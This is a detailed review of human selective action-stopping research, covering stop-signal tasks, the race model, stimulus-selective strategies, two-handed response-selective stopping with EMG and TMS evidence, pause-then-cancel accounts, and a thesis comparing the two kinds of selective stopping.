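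The experiments do not rule out different strategies, though. Verbruggen and Logan showed that capacity sharing could produce the patterns, but left fitting a mathematical model to the data for later work. Some of the slowing might also come from a brief automatic pause that surprising signals cause regardless of their meaning. A pause of the same length in both groups could not explain why a changing signal was more disruptive, but it might account for part of the 93 milliseconds of slowing in the other group. Most of the extra errors after ignore signals were presses towards the side where the signal appeared, so preparing the second response may also have interfered. Bissett and Logan found similar patterns in tasks without a second response, so that interference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

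The timing of the second key press gives mixed support to the idea that a changing signal slowed the decision. With a changing signal, the press came 52 milliseconds later in the first experiment and 101 milliseconds later in the second, but there was no reliable difference in the last two. In those last two, the cue was a picture of the valid signal, which reduced the demand on memory. Verbruggen and Logan suspect that the difficulty lay more in retrieving the rule or comparing the signal with it than in switching between rules.

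The strategy labels may also be wrong for many individuals. Verbruggen and Logan calculated a 95% confidence interval around each person's average go time and treated the averages for failed stops and ignore responses as different from the go average if they fell outside it. But each person contributed about 576 go trials and only about 24 failed stops, and the interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in the smaller sample. If a person's failed stops and go responses had the same true average and were equally variable, the measured average for failed stops would still fall outside the interval about 70% of the time. This noise affects both groups, though, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

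Their results also do not fit easily with the earlier finding about signal frequency. Three-quarters of the signals in these experiments were ones to ignore, which should have discouraged people from stopping to every signal. Yet most people with a constant signal showed the stop-then-discriminate pattern. Capacity sharing explains this fairly well, since an easy judgement produces that pattern whatever the proportion of signals to ignore. It can also account for the earlier finding if, as Verbruggen and Logan suggest, people give more capacity to the signal when it is likely to mean stop.

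### Brain activity in people with different patterns

If the strategies used different stopping processes, brain activity during successful stops should differ between the people who use them. Sebastian and colleagues scanned the brains of 87 people performing a stimulus-selective task and analysed the scans separately by strategy. Activity differed between the strategies when a signal captured attention without requiring a stop, but not during outright stopping.

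This fits the idea that people suppress a movement in much the same way whichever strategy they use. It also fits the idea that stop-then-discriminate is a real strategy, because only people who stop to every signal should show signs of stopping and restarting after an ignore signal.

However, functional MRI measures changes in blood flow over seconds, so it cannot show whether a person judged the signal before or after stopping. Two strategies that involve the same steps in a different order could look alike. The groups will also tend to differ in how long they spend responding after ignore signals, because the sorting procedure uses those response times. Some of the difference in brain activity on those trials could simply reflect the extra time.

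*Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* compared trials with a stop signal to trials with an ignore signal. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies near the top of the brain towards the front, was higher on successful stops than after ignore signals. The inferior frontal gyrus, a region often linked to stopping, showed no such difference on either side of the brain. The brain's response therefore seems to be partly common to both signals and partly dependent on what the signal means. The timing of responses shows a similar division.

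### When the two signals begin to differ

The sorting procedure reduces a set of response times to three averages. In *Non-decision time*, a preprint that the journal *eLife* published with its reviews, Statham and colleagues (2026) instead look for the moment when a signal begins to change people's responses.

Statham and colleagues line up all response times with the onset of the signal. At first, responses are equally common with and without a signal, because they were already too far advanced for the signal to affect them. Then responses become rarer on trials with a signal. They call the time from the signal to this point T0. It covers the time information takes to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that control the response, plus the time a movement takes to get from there to the button.

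The fall happens after both kinds of signal. A little later, responses recover after ignore signals but stay rare after stop signals. The time from the signal to this split is TS, and the selective stopping delay is

selective stopping delay = TS − T0

Suppose responses start to become less frequent 190 milliseconds after either signal, and the response rates for the two signals begin to differ at 250 milliseconds. The selective stopping delay is then the difference, 60 milliseconds. This is a different quantity from the stopping delay in two-handed tasks. It includes the time a person needs to tell the signals apart, so it does not measure suppression alone.

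Statham and colleagues tested 37 people. A black or white dot appeared to the left or right, and participants pressed a button on that side or, in other blocks, looked at the dot. On half of the trials, a second dot followed on the opposite side after 80 to 160 milliseconds. Participants had to ignore it if it was the same colour as the first dot and stop their response if it was a different colour. Each person completed 1,000 go trials, 500 stop trials and 500 ignore trials with the hands, and the same numbers with the eyes.

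For button presses, T0, the time before a signal can have a visible effect, averaged 192 milliseconds, which was most of the average SSRT of 266 milliseconds. T0 also accounted for about 40% of the differences in SSRT between people, so a person can evidently have a long SSRT for button presses partly because their senses or muscles are slow. For eye movements, T0 was 60 milliseconds and the SSRT 174, and T0 accounted for only 7% of the differences.

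The number of responses began to fall at about the same time after stop and ignore signals, and differed between the two only later, so the earliest effect of a signal was not selective. This resembles the stop-then-discriminate strategy, but Statham and colleagues interpret the early effect as mainly automatic interference, which does not require people to have chosen a strategy.

Their data also show a weakness in the sorting procedure. Two participants pressed the button almost as quickly after ignore signals as when there was no signal, so their averages would suggest independent discriminate-then-stop. But both showed a clear early fall in responses after the ignore signal, which means it had disturbed their go process even though it barely changed their averages.

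People stopped their eyes faster than their hands, as measured by stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). But the selective stopping delay was 71 milliseconds longer for the eyes than for the hands. Across participants, the delays for eyes and hands were only weakly related.

One of the three reviewers doubted the data because many participants' success rates hardly fell as the delay grew, and some never came near 50%. The reviewer took this to mean that many people were not really responding to the stop signal. Statham and colleagues replied that their delays covered only 80 milliseconds, a range over which other studies find similar changes, and that the relation between SSRT and T0 held among participants whose success rate crossed 50%.

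Another reviewer objected that the selective stopping delay is a difference between two noisy estimates and that the preprint does not report its reliability. For button presses, seven people had negative delays, which would mean that they distinguished the signals before the signals had any effect. The delay was also unrelated to SSRT and to how often people stopped. Statham and colleagues present this as an advantage because it suggests that the measure is free of the SSRT's problems, but an unreliable measure would also show no relation to either. They accepted the reviewer's point and promised reliability figures.

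The same reviewer criticised the researchers for adjusting some of the time points visually while knowing the condition, and questioned the reversal between eyes and hands. TS came later for the hands, and the eyes seem slower only once T0 is subtracted, which is about 130 milliseconds longer for the hands. The reversal therefore depends on whether subtracting all of T0 is the right correction. Participants also received feedback on their stopping only after the button-press blocks.

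The measure is promising for measuring when selection occurs within a stimulus-selective task, but less suited to comparing that task with simple stopping. Simple stopping has no ignore signal, so there is no split to find and no selective stopping delay.

### What different strategies mean for a single stopping ability

If people use different strategies, an SSRT from a stimulus-selective task means something different for each strategy. For someone who stops to every signal and judges it afterwards, the SSRT measures the same thing as in simple stopping. For someone who judges the signal first without disturbing the go process, it also includes the time taken to judge. For someone whose judgement slows the go process, the race model does not apply and the SSRT is not valid.

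Suppose everyone suppresses movements equally fast and takes 60 milliseconds to judge a signal. If half of a group stops before judging the signal and the other half judges it first without disturbing the go process, the group's average SSRT will be 30 milliseconds longer than in simple stopping. This average combines people whose SSRT is unchanged with people whose SSRT is 60 milliseconds longer, and none of them has a second stopping process.

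As a safeguard, researchers usually leave out people with slow failed stops, but that makes this harder to see because they are the ones with the dependent pattern. When ignore signals are common, the exclusion could remove most of the sample, and the average would then describe a minority who did the task differently.

These differences in strategy also make correlations between selective and simple stopping hard to interpret. People who stop to every signal are doing almost the same thing as in simple stopping, so their scores on the two tasks should agree well. A high correlation could therefore arise because participants avoided selective stopping, and it would then be weak evidence that the two are one ability. A low correlation could arise because only some people's scores include the judgement about the signal, even if everyone suppresses movements with the same process.

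The three strategies differ in when people judge the signal and whether judging it slows the response. Sebastian and colleagues found no difference in the stopping itself, so none of this is evidence for several stopping mechanisms. But the range of strategies means a person can succeed at a selective task without stopping selectively. To find out whether someone can stop to one signal without another disturbing their response, researchers have to examine responses after the ignore signal as closely as the stops.

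## How people stop one part of an action and continue the rest

When people stop one hand of a two-handed press, the other hand usually presses 100 to 200 milliseconds late, according to *A unified account of simple and response-selective inhibition*. The task doesn't require this delay, since the signal concerns only one hand and the other hand's press was already in preparation when the signal appeared. If people could simply remove one half of the action, they should complete the other half on time.

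Researchers therefore treat the delay as a clue to how selective the stopping is. If people stop both hands and then restart one, response-selective stopping uses the same mechanism as simple stopping, with an extra action added. If people can stop one hand without interrupting the other, they may have a second kind of stopping, and the delay needs another explanation.

When people press with both hands, they seem to launch both presses with one command. In the experiment by Gronau and colleagues, the gap between the left and right presses had a standard deviation of 38 milliseconds. It would have been about 180 if the hands had worked independently. People can't cancel a single command for only one hand, so when they stop one, something else probably has to move the other.

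### A fast stop and a slower one

Aron and Verbruggen argued in 2008 that people have a selective stopping mechanism as well as a global one, and Aron linked selective stopping to preparation in a 2011 review. *Computational Mechanisms Mediating Inhibitory Control of Coordinated Eye-Hand Movements* (Jana, Gopal and Murthy, 2021) describes how the two might work. When people have to stop suddenly, a fast route from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, cuts off the drive to the whole motor cortex. To continue part of an action, people can use a longer route through neighbouring structures, which takes more time and effort but suppresses only the muscles that have to stop.

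The behavioural evidence comes from experiments in which people knew beforehand which limb they might have to stop. Marc, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process*, report that in earlier studies this knowledge shortened the stopping delay but lengthened the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). One would expect this trade-off if people had switched from a fast global stop to a slow selective one.

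Other studies found no such trade-off. Salomoni, Gronau and colleagues (2023) report in *Proactive cues facilitate faster action reprogramming, but not stopping* that some studies found a longer SSRT with advance knowledge, some a shorter one, and some no difference. They attribute these conflicting results to the measure itself. The race model leaves out the process that moves the continuing hand, so an SSRT from this task has no clear meaning.

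A longer SSRT also appears when people cannot prepare a selective stop. In *Failed Stopping Transiently Suppresses the Electromyogram in Task-Irrelevant Muscles*, Mills, Fisher and colleagues (2025) mixed all the kinds of stop at random, so nobody could prepare to stop one hand in particular. The SSRT was 287 milliseconds when both hands had to stop, 310 when only the left did, and 314 when only the right did. The extra 25 milliseconds or so are therefore not good evidence of a prepared mechanism. By contrast, participants in the study by Marc and colleagues knew which limb to stop, and their SSRTs were 155 milliseconds for the wrist and 141 for the foot, compared with 162 for both together. With only nine participants, a real difference could easily have been missed, but the results don't suggest a slower mechanism.

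### Stop both hands, then restart one

Most explanations of the delay assume that people stop everything first. The best-developed version is the activation-threshold model, which MacDonald and colleagues published in 2014 and extended in 2017. As Gronau and colleagues describe it, the model has these steps:

1. The signal to act starts a joint response. Activation for both hands rises towards a threshold, and both hands press when it gets there.
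2. If the stop signal arrives in time, it raises the threshold for both hands, so the joint response falls short.
3. The person prepares a new response for the hand that should continue, and extra activation carries it over the raised threshold.

The model explains why the hand that continues responds late, since it has to wait for a restart. It also explains why muscle activity is usually stronger in a one-handed press than in a two-handed press, since the activation has to overcome a higher threshold. In MacDonald and colleagues' simulations, the restart began at least 60 milliseconds after the threshold started to rise, and usually much later.

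### Stop and start at the same moment

Gronau and his co-authors propose a different sequence in their simultaneously-inhibit-and-start model. The signal to act still starts a joint response. The stop signal then starts two processes at the same time: a stop process that races against the joint response, and a new response for the hand that should continue. If the stop process wins, it cancels the joint response, and the new one-handed response arrives a little later.

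In this model the second hand is late mainly because its response started late. It began at the stop signal, whereas an ordinary two-handed press begins at the signal to act. Therefore

stopping delay = stop-signal delay − (two-handed response time − one-handed response time)

where the one-handed time runs from the stop signal. When Gronau and colleagues fitted the model to presses on soft buttons, a two-handed response took about 460 milliseconds, a one-handed response about 410, and the stop process about 220. Suppose the stop signal comes 150 milliseconds after the signal to act. The stop process finishes at 370 milliseconds, the one-handed press comes at 560, and the stopping delay is 100. If the stop signal comes at 250 milliseconds, the delay is 200. The model can therefore produce the whole of the usual range without any pause or interference.

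A restart could also produce a press at 560 milliseconds, if the person waited until 370 milliseconds to start the new response and then needed only 190 more because the hand was already partly prepared. The stopping delay would also grow with the stop-signal delay in much the same way, since in both models the second response depends on when the stop signal arrives. The lateness of the press therefore cannot show which model is right, and muscle activity before the press is more informative.

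### What the muscles show between the stop and the press

Gronau and colleagues' 28 participants pressed two buttons, one with each hand, when a pair of green arrows appeared. On 30% of trials, the left arrow, the right arrow or both then turned red, with equal frequency, and the participant had to hold back the matching hand or hands. Each person completed 1,200 trials, half of them with buttons that needed over seven times as much force as those used in the other half. A stiff button takes longer to press, which gives people more time to cancel a response that has already reached the muscle.

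On many trials, the electromyography (EMG) recordings showed a small burst of muscle activity that died away before the press, then a second burst that produced the press. With stiff buttons, this happened on about half of the successful one-handed stops. The first burst usually appeared in both hands at nearly the same time, even though only one hand had to stop, so it was evidently part of the joint response. Activity in the two hands was almost identical until about 180 milliseconds after the stop signal, when the continuing hand began its own response.

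If people have to restart, there should be a quiet interval between the two bursts. If the new response starts at the stop signal, the interval should vary widely, and the second burst should sometimes begin while the first is still fading. The recordings fit the second prediction better. Many intervals were close to 20 milliseconds, the shortest the method could detect. Other trials had a single burst with a long early slope, as if the two had merged. Salomoni and colleagues later found the same continuous spread of intervals, from 273 milliseconds down to the 20-millisecond limit.

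This is good evidence against a long, fixed restart, but weaker evidence against one that varies in length and is sometimes very short. Gronau and colleagues did not fit the activation-threshold model to their data, so they compared the detailed fit of one model with a general prediction of the other. The merged bursts could also have another explanation, because a one-handed response that builds up slowly would have a long early slope even without a cancelled response inside it.

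The measured stopping times also depend on which bursts count as cancelled. Gronau and colleagues counted a burst only if it peaked before the final burst began. Earlier researchers did not use this rule, and some of their cancelled bursts peaked as much as 219 milliseconds after the burst that produced the press. Those cannot have been remnants of the original two-handed response. Gronau and colleagues are probably right to exclude them, but the rule comes from their own theory.

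In Mills and colleagues' data, cancelled bursts in the right hand peaked 138 milliseconds after the signal when both hands had to stop and 380 milliseconds after it when only the right hand did. This gap may exaggerate how much slower it is to stop one hand, because some of the bursts in the right-only condition were probably by-products of the left hand's movement. Their average peak of 380 milliseconds came later than the peak in the hand that was supposed to move (352 milliseconds). The average also rests on only four or five bursts per person.

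With the stricter rule, muscle activity in Gronau and colleagues' experiment began to fall about 110 milliseconds after the signal, with no reliable difference between stopping one hand and stopping both. These recordings are a more direct test of equal speed than the mathematical model, which used the same distribution of stopping times for both kinds of stop. The model's good fit shows that one distribution is enough to describe the data, but the researchers did not estimate separate distributions for the two kinds of stop and find them equal.

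### When people know which hand may have to stop

If people have a slow selective mechanism that they can prepare, a warning should lead them to use it. Salomoni and colleagues tested 37 people with and without a warning cue, which told them at the start of each trial which hand they might have to stop. A stop signal for one hand followed on a third of the trials. The table gives their average times in milliseconds.

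| | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two-handed press, no stop signal | 451 | 480 |
| Stop-signal delay | 238 | 267 |
| Press of the continuing hand, from the stop signal | 316 | 289 |
| Press of the continuing hand, from the signal to act | 554 | 555 |
| Reported stopping delay | 97 | 68 |
| Fall in muscle activity, from the stop signal | 130 | 122 |

The cue did not slow stopping. Muscle activity fell 8 milliseconds sooner with a cue, a difference that Salomoni and colleagues consider negligible. This counts against the two-mechanism account, which predicts a slower stop when people prepare to be selective. However, stopping could be timed only when a burst of muscle activity began and was then cancelled, which happened in 15% of successful stops with a cue and 20% without one. People may have used a slower mechanism for the rest.

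The stopping delay was shorter with a cue. Salomoni and colleagues attribute this partly to slower two-handed presses and partly to a faster one-handed response, since the continuing hand pressed 27 milliseconds sooner after the stop signal. But the one-handed response was faster only when timed from the stop signal. Timed from the signal to act, the continuing hand took the same time to press with or without a cue. The stop signal came 29 milliseconds later with a cue, which gave the hand 29 milliseconds more to prepare before the stop signal. If some of that preparation survives the stop, the hand would seem faster when timed from the stop signal even if the cue had not helped it.

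Some preparation does seem to survive. Even without a cue, people took 316 milliseconds to press with one hand after the stop signal, but 451 milliseconds to press with both hands after the signal to act. Gronau and colleagues had expected similar times, because both responses should depend on the same brain processes. A response that starts from nothing is unlikely to be 135 milliseconds faster. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, but presses within 100 milliseconds of the stop signal were rare. More likely, the hand was already partly prepared, and the "new" response builds on what remains of the old one.

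### Late errors and the case for two steps

Both models allow for a second response, but they differ on how it can fail. In the basic version of the simultaneous model, people fail to stop when the joint response finishes first or when the stop signal doesn't trigger any process. Neither kind of failure should be slower on average than an ordinary response, but Marc and colleagues found failures that were slower on average.

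Their nine participants extended a wrist and lifted a foot together. A red octagon told them to stop both, and an octagon with a picture of a hand or a foot told them to stop only that limb. The instruction was always the same in some blocks, while in others the three signals came in random order, so people learned what to stop only when the signal appeared. The researchers timed each movement from the start of muscle activity.

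In the mixed blocks, when people should have stopped the wrist but moved it anyway, the wrist began to move after 600 milliseconds on average, compared with 472 on trials without a stop signal. Marc and colleagues call these late failures restart errors. They propose that the person stopped both limbs, then started the foot again as instructed, and the wrist moved too because the two were still linked. On most of the late failures the correct limb did move, as this explanation requires.

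The researchers then removed every failure that came after the stop process should have ended. The remaining failures were faster than ordinary responses, as the race model predicts. This result adds little support for the model, because removing the slowest failures was bound to lower the average response time.

Restart errors are better evidence that a second response exists than that it has to wait. A one-handed (or one-footed) response that began at the stop signal could just as easily make the other limb move too. The simultaneous model doesn't link the limbs in the second response, but one could add that link without adding a wait.

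The stopping delays are harder for that model to explain. They were much longer than in the two-handed tasks:

| Limb that continued | Signal known in advance | Signal not known |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | 226 ms | 419 ms |
| Wrist | 181 ms | 354 ms |

A late start does not account for the largest of these delays. When the signals were mixed, the foot's muscle became active 933 milliseconds after the signal to act. The stop signal came about 300 milliseconds after the signal to act, judging by the failed trials, and it usually comes sooner in trials where people stop successfully. The foot therefore took more than 600 milliseconds to respond after the stop signal, compared with 514 milliseconds for an ordinary response. This second response was slower than the original, whereas in the studies by Gronau and Salomoni it was faster.

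The extra time could come from a restart, or equally from people having to read the picture and work out which limb to move, just as judging a signal takes time in stimulus-selective stopping. The effect of advance knowledge favours the second explanation, at least in part. When people knew which limb would stop, the same subtraction gives a foot response of roughly 350 to 425 milliseconds, again faster than the original. A restart should have been necessary in both cases, but people had to interpret the signal only in the mixed blocks.

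### Whether the brake acts on the whole body

All of this concerns the response that continues, and the stop itself might still act on one hand, both hands, or every muscle. Researchers can test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch. A smaller twitch means the path from the brain to that muscle is less ready to act.

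When people stop an action, the twitches shrink even in muscles the task doesn't use, an effect called global suppression. Jana and colleagues cite experiments in which stopping a hand movement reduced twitches in the leg, and stopping speech or an eye movement reduced them in the hand. Salomoni and colleagues report that in two-handed tasks, the suppression also affects the hand that should continue, about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the signal to stop. About 50 milliseconds before that hand presses, its twitches become larger than usual.

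Mills and colleagues found the same kind of suppression without using magnetic pulses. Eighteen people lifted both index fingers when two rising bars reached a line, and pressed their little fingers against the table throughout. On some trials one or both bars stopped early, which signalled the person to keep the index finger on that side down. The little fingers had no part in lifting or stopping, but when people failed to stop, activity in the little-finger muscles dipped between about 140 and 210 milliseconds after the signal. The dip appeared in both hands whether the signal was for the left hand, the right hand or both, and the researchers found no difference between the three cases at any moment.

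People evidently engage a broad brake even when they are told to stop only one hand and fail to do so. But the evidence for this is limited. The dip was clear only on failed stops, where both index fingers lifted, so the trials compared all ended in the same movement. The pattern was less consistent on successful stops, where one hand stopped while the other moved. The muscles measured were also close to those that lifted the index fingers, and a sample of 18 could miss a small additional effect on the hand that had to stop.

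A brief global brake is compatible with either account of the second response. In Salomoni and colleagues' study, when there was no cue, muscle activity in the continuing hand began on average 207 milliseconds after the stop signal, around the time the dip ended in the other experiment. The tasks differ, so the similar timing may be a coincidence. Still, a brake lasting about 70 milliseconds need not delay a response that has only just begun to form.

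### A pause, and perhaps something after it

Researchers disagree about whether stopping consists only of global suppression. In the pause-then-cancel model, global suppression is the first of two stages. Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, explain that any striking event triggers a quick pause of the whole motor system, even if the event doesn't call for a stop. A slower process then suppresses the specific movement the person has to cancel. Mills and colleagues describe the second stage more broadly, as revising a movement or cancelling it completely. In that version people pause and then adjust the action, which would suit a task where one hand has to continue.

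The main argument for the model is that global suppression is not specific to stopping. Tatz and colleagues point out that it also follows surprising events, with the same delay, in tasks that never require stopping. If the same suppression occurs when people still complete the action, another process must determine whether they complete it.

Tatz and colleagues looked for that further process in the forearm muscles. Participants alternated between stopping a key press and stopping themselves from saying a letter aloud, and only the key press required the muscle being measured. If stopping has a targeted stage, that muscle should be suppressed more when the key press has to be stopped, especially late in the stopping process. They report this pattern. Preparing to press raises the muscle's readiness, and they infer that extra suppression was needed to lower it again.

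The inference is reasonable, but readiness might also fall because the preparation ended, with no second process acting on it. The silent period that follows a magnetic pulse also lengthened most at the later time, as expected if that stage is targeted. But the researchers analysed the silent period only in the key-press task. Without the same measure in an irrelevant muscle, it cannot show that the later suppression was targeted.

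Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues think the second stage is unnecessary. In their finger-press data, muscle activity ended 201 milliseconds after the stop signal, before the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) of 217 milliseconds. In the reaching task, they used TMS to measure the readiness of a muscle in the idle hand and found that global suppression began at about 150 milliseconds, when activity in the working arm was also falling. They argue that if the command to move has already ended while global suppression is still active, no later process is needed to cancel it.

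They also found that how long global suppression lasts depends on what the body has to do next. If people stopped before the arm had moved, it lasted until at least 300 milliseconds after the signal. If the arm was already moving, it ended by about 200 milliseconds, just as the opposing muscles switched on to slow the arm down. People can evidently end global suppression quickly when they need to act, which makes it easier to see how a hand could continue soon after a stop that affects the whole body.

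The timing does not entirely rule out a second stage. Muscle activity ended before the SSRT on only about two-thirds of the successful finger-press stops. Some researchers, including Hervault and Wessel (2025), have proposed that a brain wave called the P3 reflects the cancelling process. Tatz and colleagues found that the P3 began at about 200 milliseconds, close to when activity in the finger muscles ended. A cancelling process could therefore have helped end the burst. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that other brain structures may play a part, but argue that any separate cancelling process would have very little time to work.

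Their experiments also required people to stop the whole movement. Even if global suppression is enough for that, it may not be enough when one part of an action has to continue. The pause-then-cancel model can easily account for selectivity in its second stage, when actions are cancelled. If people have only global suppression, they must achieve selectivity through what they start or restart afterwards.

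### When the eyes and hand share one command

The accounts so far assume that the parts of the action begin together. Jana and colleagues review a series of experiments on looking and reaching in which the two movements did not always begin together, and people stopped them differently when they didn't.

When people look at a target and reach for it, the hand starts moving about 80 to 100 milliseconds after the eyes. In one task, where the same target cued both movements, eye and hand reaction times had a correlation of about 0.8 and varied by similar amounts. A single command followed by a fixed delay for the heavier arm would produce this pattern. In a second task, the target cued only the eyes, and an occasional tone signaled people to move the hand as well. The correlation fell to about 0.3, and hand reaction times varied more than eye reaction times, which suggests separate commands.

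The researchers then made the target jump on 40% of trials, so people had to cancel the first movement and go to the new target. When eye and hand shared a cue, a model with one stop process for both reproduced the results and a model with two did not. When the cues were separate, only the model with two stop processes reproduced the results.

The most direct evidence is that people could not stop only the eye or only the hand when the two movements were coupled. In separate blocks, participants had to cancel the eye movement, the hand movement, or both, and they knew in advance which it would be. Yet when they had to cancel only one movement, the other stopped too, and performance was about the same in all three conditions. Advance knowledge helped people in the wrist-and-foot task, but it did not help them stop the eye and hand separately.

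The eyes usually stop faster than the hand. When people moved only one of them, the eyes took about 100 milliseconds to stop and the hand about 200. A difference remained when people moved both together, which would seem to require two stop processes. Jana and colleagues explain it with a single stop process and a point of no return. Once the eyes have moved, the last 45 milliseconds of preparation for the reach can no longer be stopped. When they allow for this, the two stopping times agree. But this explanation came from fitting a model, and in that experiment a model with separate stop processes fitted the data equally well. The researchers preferred the single process because it needed fewer assumptions.

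The two tasks also differed in ways other than how closely people linked the movements. Only one used a tone, and the hand moved on every trial in one task but only on some trials in the other. The experiments therefore make coupling a strong candidate for the cause but do not isolate it. Work on two-handed tasks also supports this explanation. Mills and colleagues report that the stopping delay is smaller when people prepare the hands less as a unit.

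Coupling might also affect how widely stopping suppresses other muscles. In earlier one-handed stopping tasks, the same laboratory found no dip in muscle activity in the other hand. Mills and colleagues suspect this was because the hands were not working together. But the TMS experiments found suppression in the hand when people stopped speaking, even though people do not normally couple speech and hand movements. EMG may just be less sensitive to the effect than TMS.

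Jana and colleagues propose that people use the global mechanism for coupled movements and the selective one for separate movements. There would still be two mechanisms, and the choice between them would depend on how the person planned the action. A simpler possibility is that when two movements have separate commands, the same kind of stop can act on one command and leave the other alone. A cyclist who learns to stop pedalling while still steering would then have learned to plan the two movements separately, and would not need a new way of stopping.

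### Where the rival accounts agree

The activation-threshold model, the simultaneous model and the single-stop account of eye and hand all treat a tightly coordinated action as one command. In these models, people stop one part by cancelling the whole command, so the part that continues needs a separate response. The models differ on when that response begins, and researchers also disagree about whether a targeted stopping process follows a global stop. Only the two-mechanism account holds that people can stop one part of a joint action without disturbing the other, and its main behavioural evidence is an estimate of stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) that the race model cannot properly justify in this task.

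If the shared part is right, the stopping delay mostly measures how people continue. It can even mislead about how well they stop. When the computer keeps failures at about half, the stop-signal delay settles near the two-handed response time minus the SSRT. Putting this into the simultaneous model's formula gives

stopping delay ≈ one-handed response time − SSRT

Salomoni and colleagues' results without a cue fit this well. The two-handed time of 451 milliseconds and the stop-signal delay of 238 imply an SSRT of 213. Subtracting that from 316 gives 103, close to the delay they report. A second person who responds equally fast but stops 20 milliseconds sooner would get later stop signals from the computer, so their continuing hand would press 20 milliseconds later. The better stopper would therefore have the longer stopping delay, and a researcher who used the delay to measure selective control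 would rank the two people in the wrong order.

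## How to test whether the two kinds of selective stopping are one process

Experiments on stimulus-selective and response-selective stopping usually differ in their signals, responses and participants, so comparing their results can't show whether the stopping itself differs. In a better test, the same people stop the same response in both tasks. Van den Bosch ran such a test for his 2016 master's thesis at Radboud University, supervised by Bram Zandbelt and Roshan Cools. The full account appeared a year later in Nijmegen CNS's *Proceedings of the Master's Programme Cognitive Neuroscience*.

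Earlier studies of the two kinds of selective stopping found similar stop-signal reaction times (SSRTs), strategies and areas of brain activity, which suggests they may be one process. But response-selective stopping seems to need an extra decision, because after identifying the signal a person also has to choose which hand to stop.

### Four signals in one task

Participants saw one of two Japanese characters and pressed two keys together, one with each hand. They used their middle fingers for one character and their index fingers for the other. On 40% of trials, a coloured playing-card symbol appeared on top of the character 66 to 466 milliseconds later. The four symbols meant stop the left hand, stop the right hand, stop both, or ignore the symbol.

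The stop-left and stop-right trials tested response-selective stopping. The stop-both trials tested stimulus-selective stopping, because people had to distinguish the stop-both symbol from the ignore signal. Everyone prepared the same two-handed press throughout, so a difference between the two kinds of stopping could not come from the response they had prepared.

Twenty-four people performed up to 1,200 trials each in a brain scanner. One did not meet the performance criteria, and two others moved their heads too much, which left 23 people in the behavioural analysis and 21 in the brain scan analysis.

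Van den Bosch analysed the behaviour with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no difference" means the data are five times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. Bayes factors suit this question because they can provide evidence that there is no difference, whereas a non-significant result in an ordinary test cannot. He described a factor between 1 and 3 as only anecdotal evidence and one between 3 and 10 as moderate evidence.

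### Where the race model failed

The race model predicts that people fail to stop more often as the stop-signal delay grows, and everyone did. It also predicts that responses on failed stops are faster than go responses and get slower as the delay grows, but the results fit these two predictions much less well.

| | Response-selective | Stimulus-selective |
|---|---|---|
| Average failed stop (go responses averaged 583 ms) | 566 ms | 562 ms |
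| People with at least moderate evidence of faster failed stops | 9 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
| People with at least moderate evidence that failed stops slowed with delay | 2 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| People who fitted all three predictions | 2 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| People who violated at least one prediction | 91% | 74% |

Most of this did not show in the averages. Across the whole group, the evidence that failed stops were faster than go responses was about 1,000 to 1 in response-selective stopping and even stronger in stimulus-selective stopping. But the race model predicted a difference of about 60 milliseconds, and the actual differences were only 17 and 21 milliseconds, respectively.

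The percentages probably exaggerate how many people violated the model, because they include everyone whose data did not favour a prediction, even if the data were unclear. This matters most for the prediction about delay, since people rarely fail to stop at short delays. Van den Bosch had to combine the three shortest delays to have enough trials. (The paper's discussion gives the percentages as 96% and 78%, which would be one more person in each case.)

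The study also can't show that selectivity caused the violations, because it had no simple stopping task for comparison. Even in simple stopping, trigger failures can keep responses on failed stop trials from getting slower as the stop-signal delay increases. In the response-selective trials, some late two-handed presses could also be restart errors like those described in *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process*.

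Nobody fitted all three predictions in both kinds of stopping, so van den Bosch could not compare SSRTs as he had planned.

### How similar the behaviour was

Without SSRTs, the comparison relied on how often people failed to stop and how quickly they responded when they failed. Response times on failed stops differed by only 4 milliseconds on average between the two kinds of stopping. The data were 3.56 times as probable if the kind of stopping made no difference to these times than if it did, which is moderate evidence for similarity.

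The evidence on how often people failed to stop is weaker. It favoured a small difference between the two kinds by only 1.13 to 1, which is practically no evidence either way. Failure rates deserve more attention than they received, because they can reveal a difference in stopping speed without an SSRT for each person. The go task and the delays were the same for both kinds, so people should have failed more often in whichever kind they stopped more slowly. If go times were spread evenly over 400 milliseconds, stopping 20 milliseconds more slowly would add 5 percentage points to the failure rate. The near-identical curves make a large difference in speed unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

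Van den Bosch concluded that the two kinds form a "homogeneous construct", and that neither is truly selective. In his view, people stopped everything when any symbol appeared, then restarted or released whatever response was still required. He pointed out that people responded late both with the continuing hand and after ignore signals. Brain scans also showed the same regions equally active after stop-both and ignore signals.

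### Whether people really stopped everything

Late responses are weak evidence that people stopped everything and then restarted, because the capacity-sharing account and the simultaneously-inhibit-and-start model both explain them without that sequence.

The similar brain activity might also have another source, such as noticing a rare symbol. For this comparison, Van den Bosch used only the ignore-signal trials with faster responses, because he reasoned that people might have briefly begun to stop on the slower ones. These faster trials still produced the same activity as stop-both trials. If people rarely stopped and restarted on them, much of the shared activity must come from something other than stopping.

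A brief shared pause would fit the evidence better than a complete stop. Weber and colleagues describe brain-stimulation research in which stop and ignore signals suppressed the motor system similarly for about 200 milliseconds, after which suppression continued only for stop signals. They also report that ignore signals delay responses less and produce fewer cancelled muscle bursts in tasks without stop signals. So the early reaction is partly a response to surprise and partly depends on being ready to stop.

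### Brain differences that the verdict has to explain

Van den Bosch predicted that brain activity would differ if the two kinds of stopping were separate constructs, and in several places it did. Stopping one hand produced more activity than stopping both in the supplementary motor area and in premotor areas, which help plan movements. Activity also differed in the striatum on both sides of the brain. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that researchers link to stopping.

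The left pre-supplementary motor area showed a difference, but two regions often associated with stopping, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the right pre-supplementary motor area, did not.

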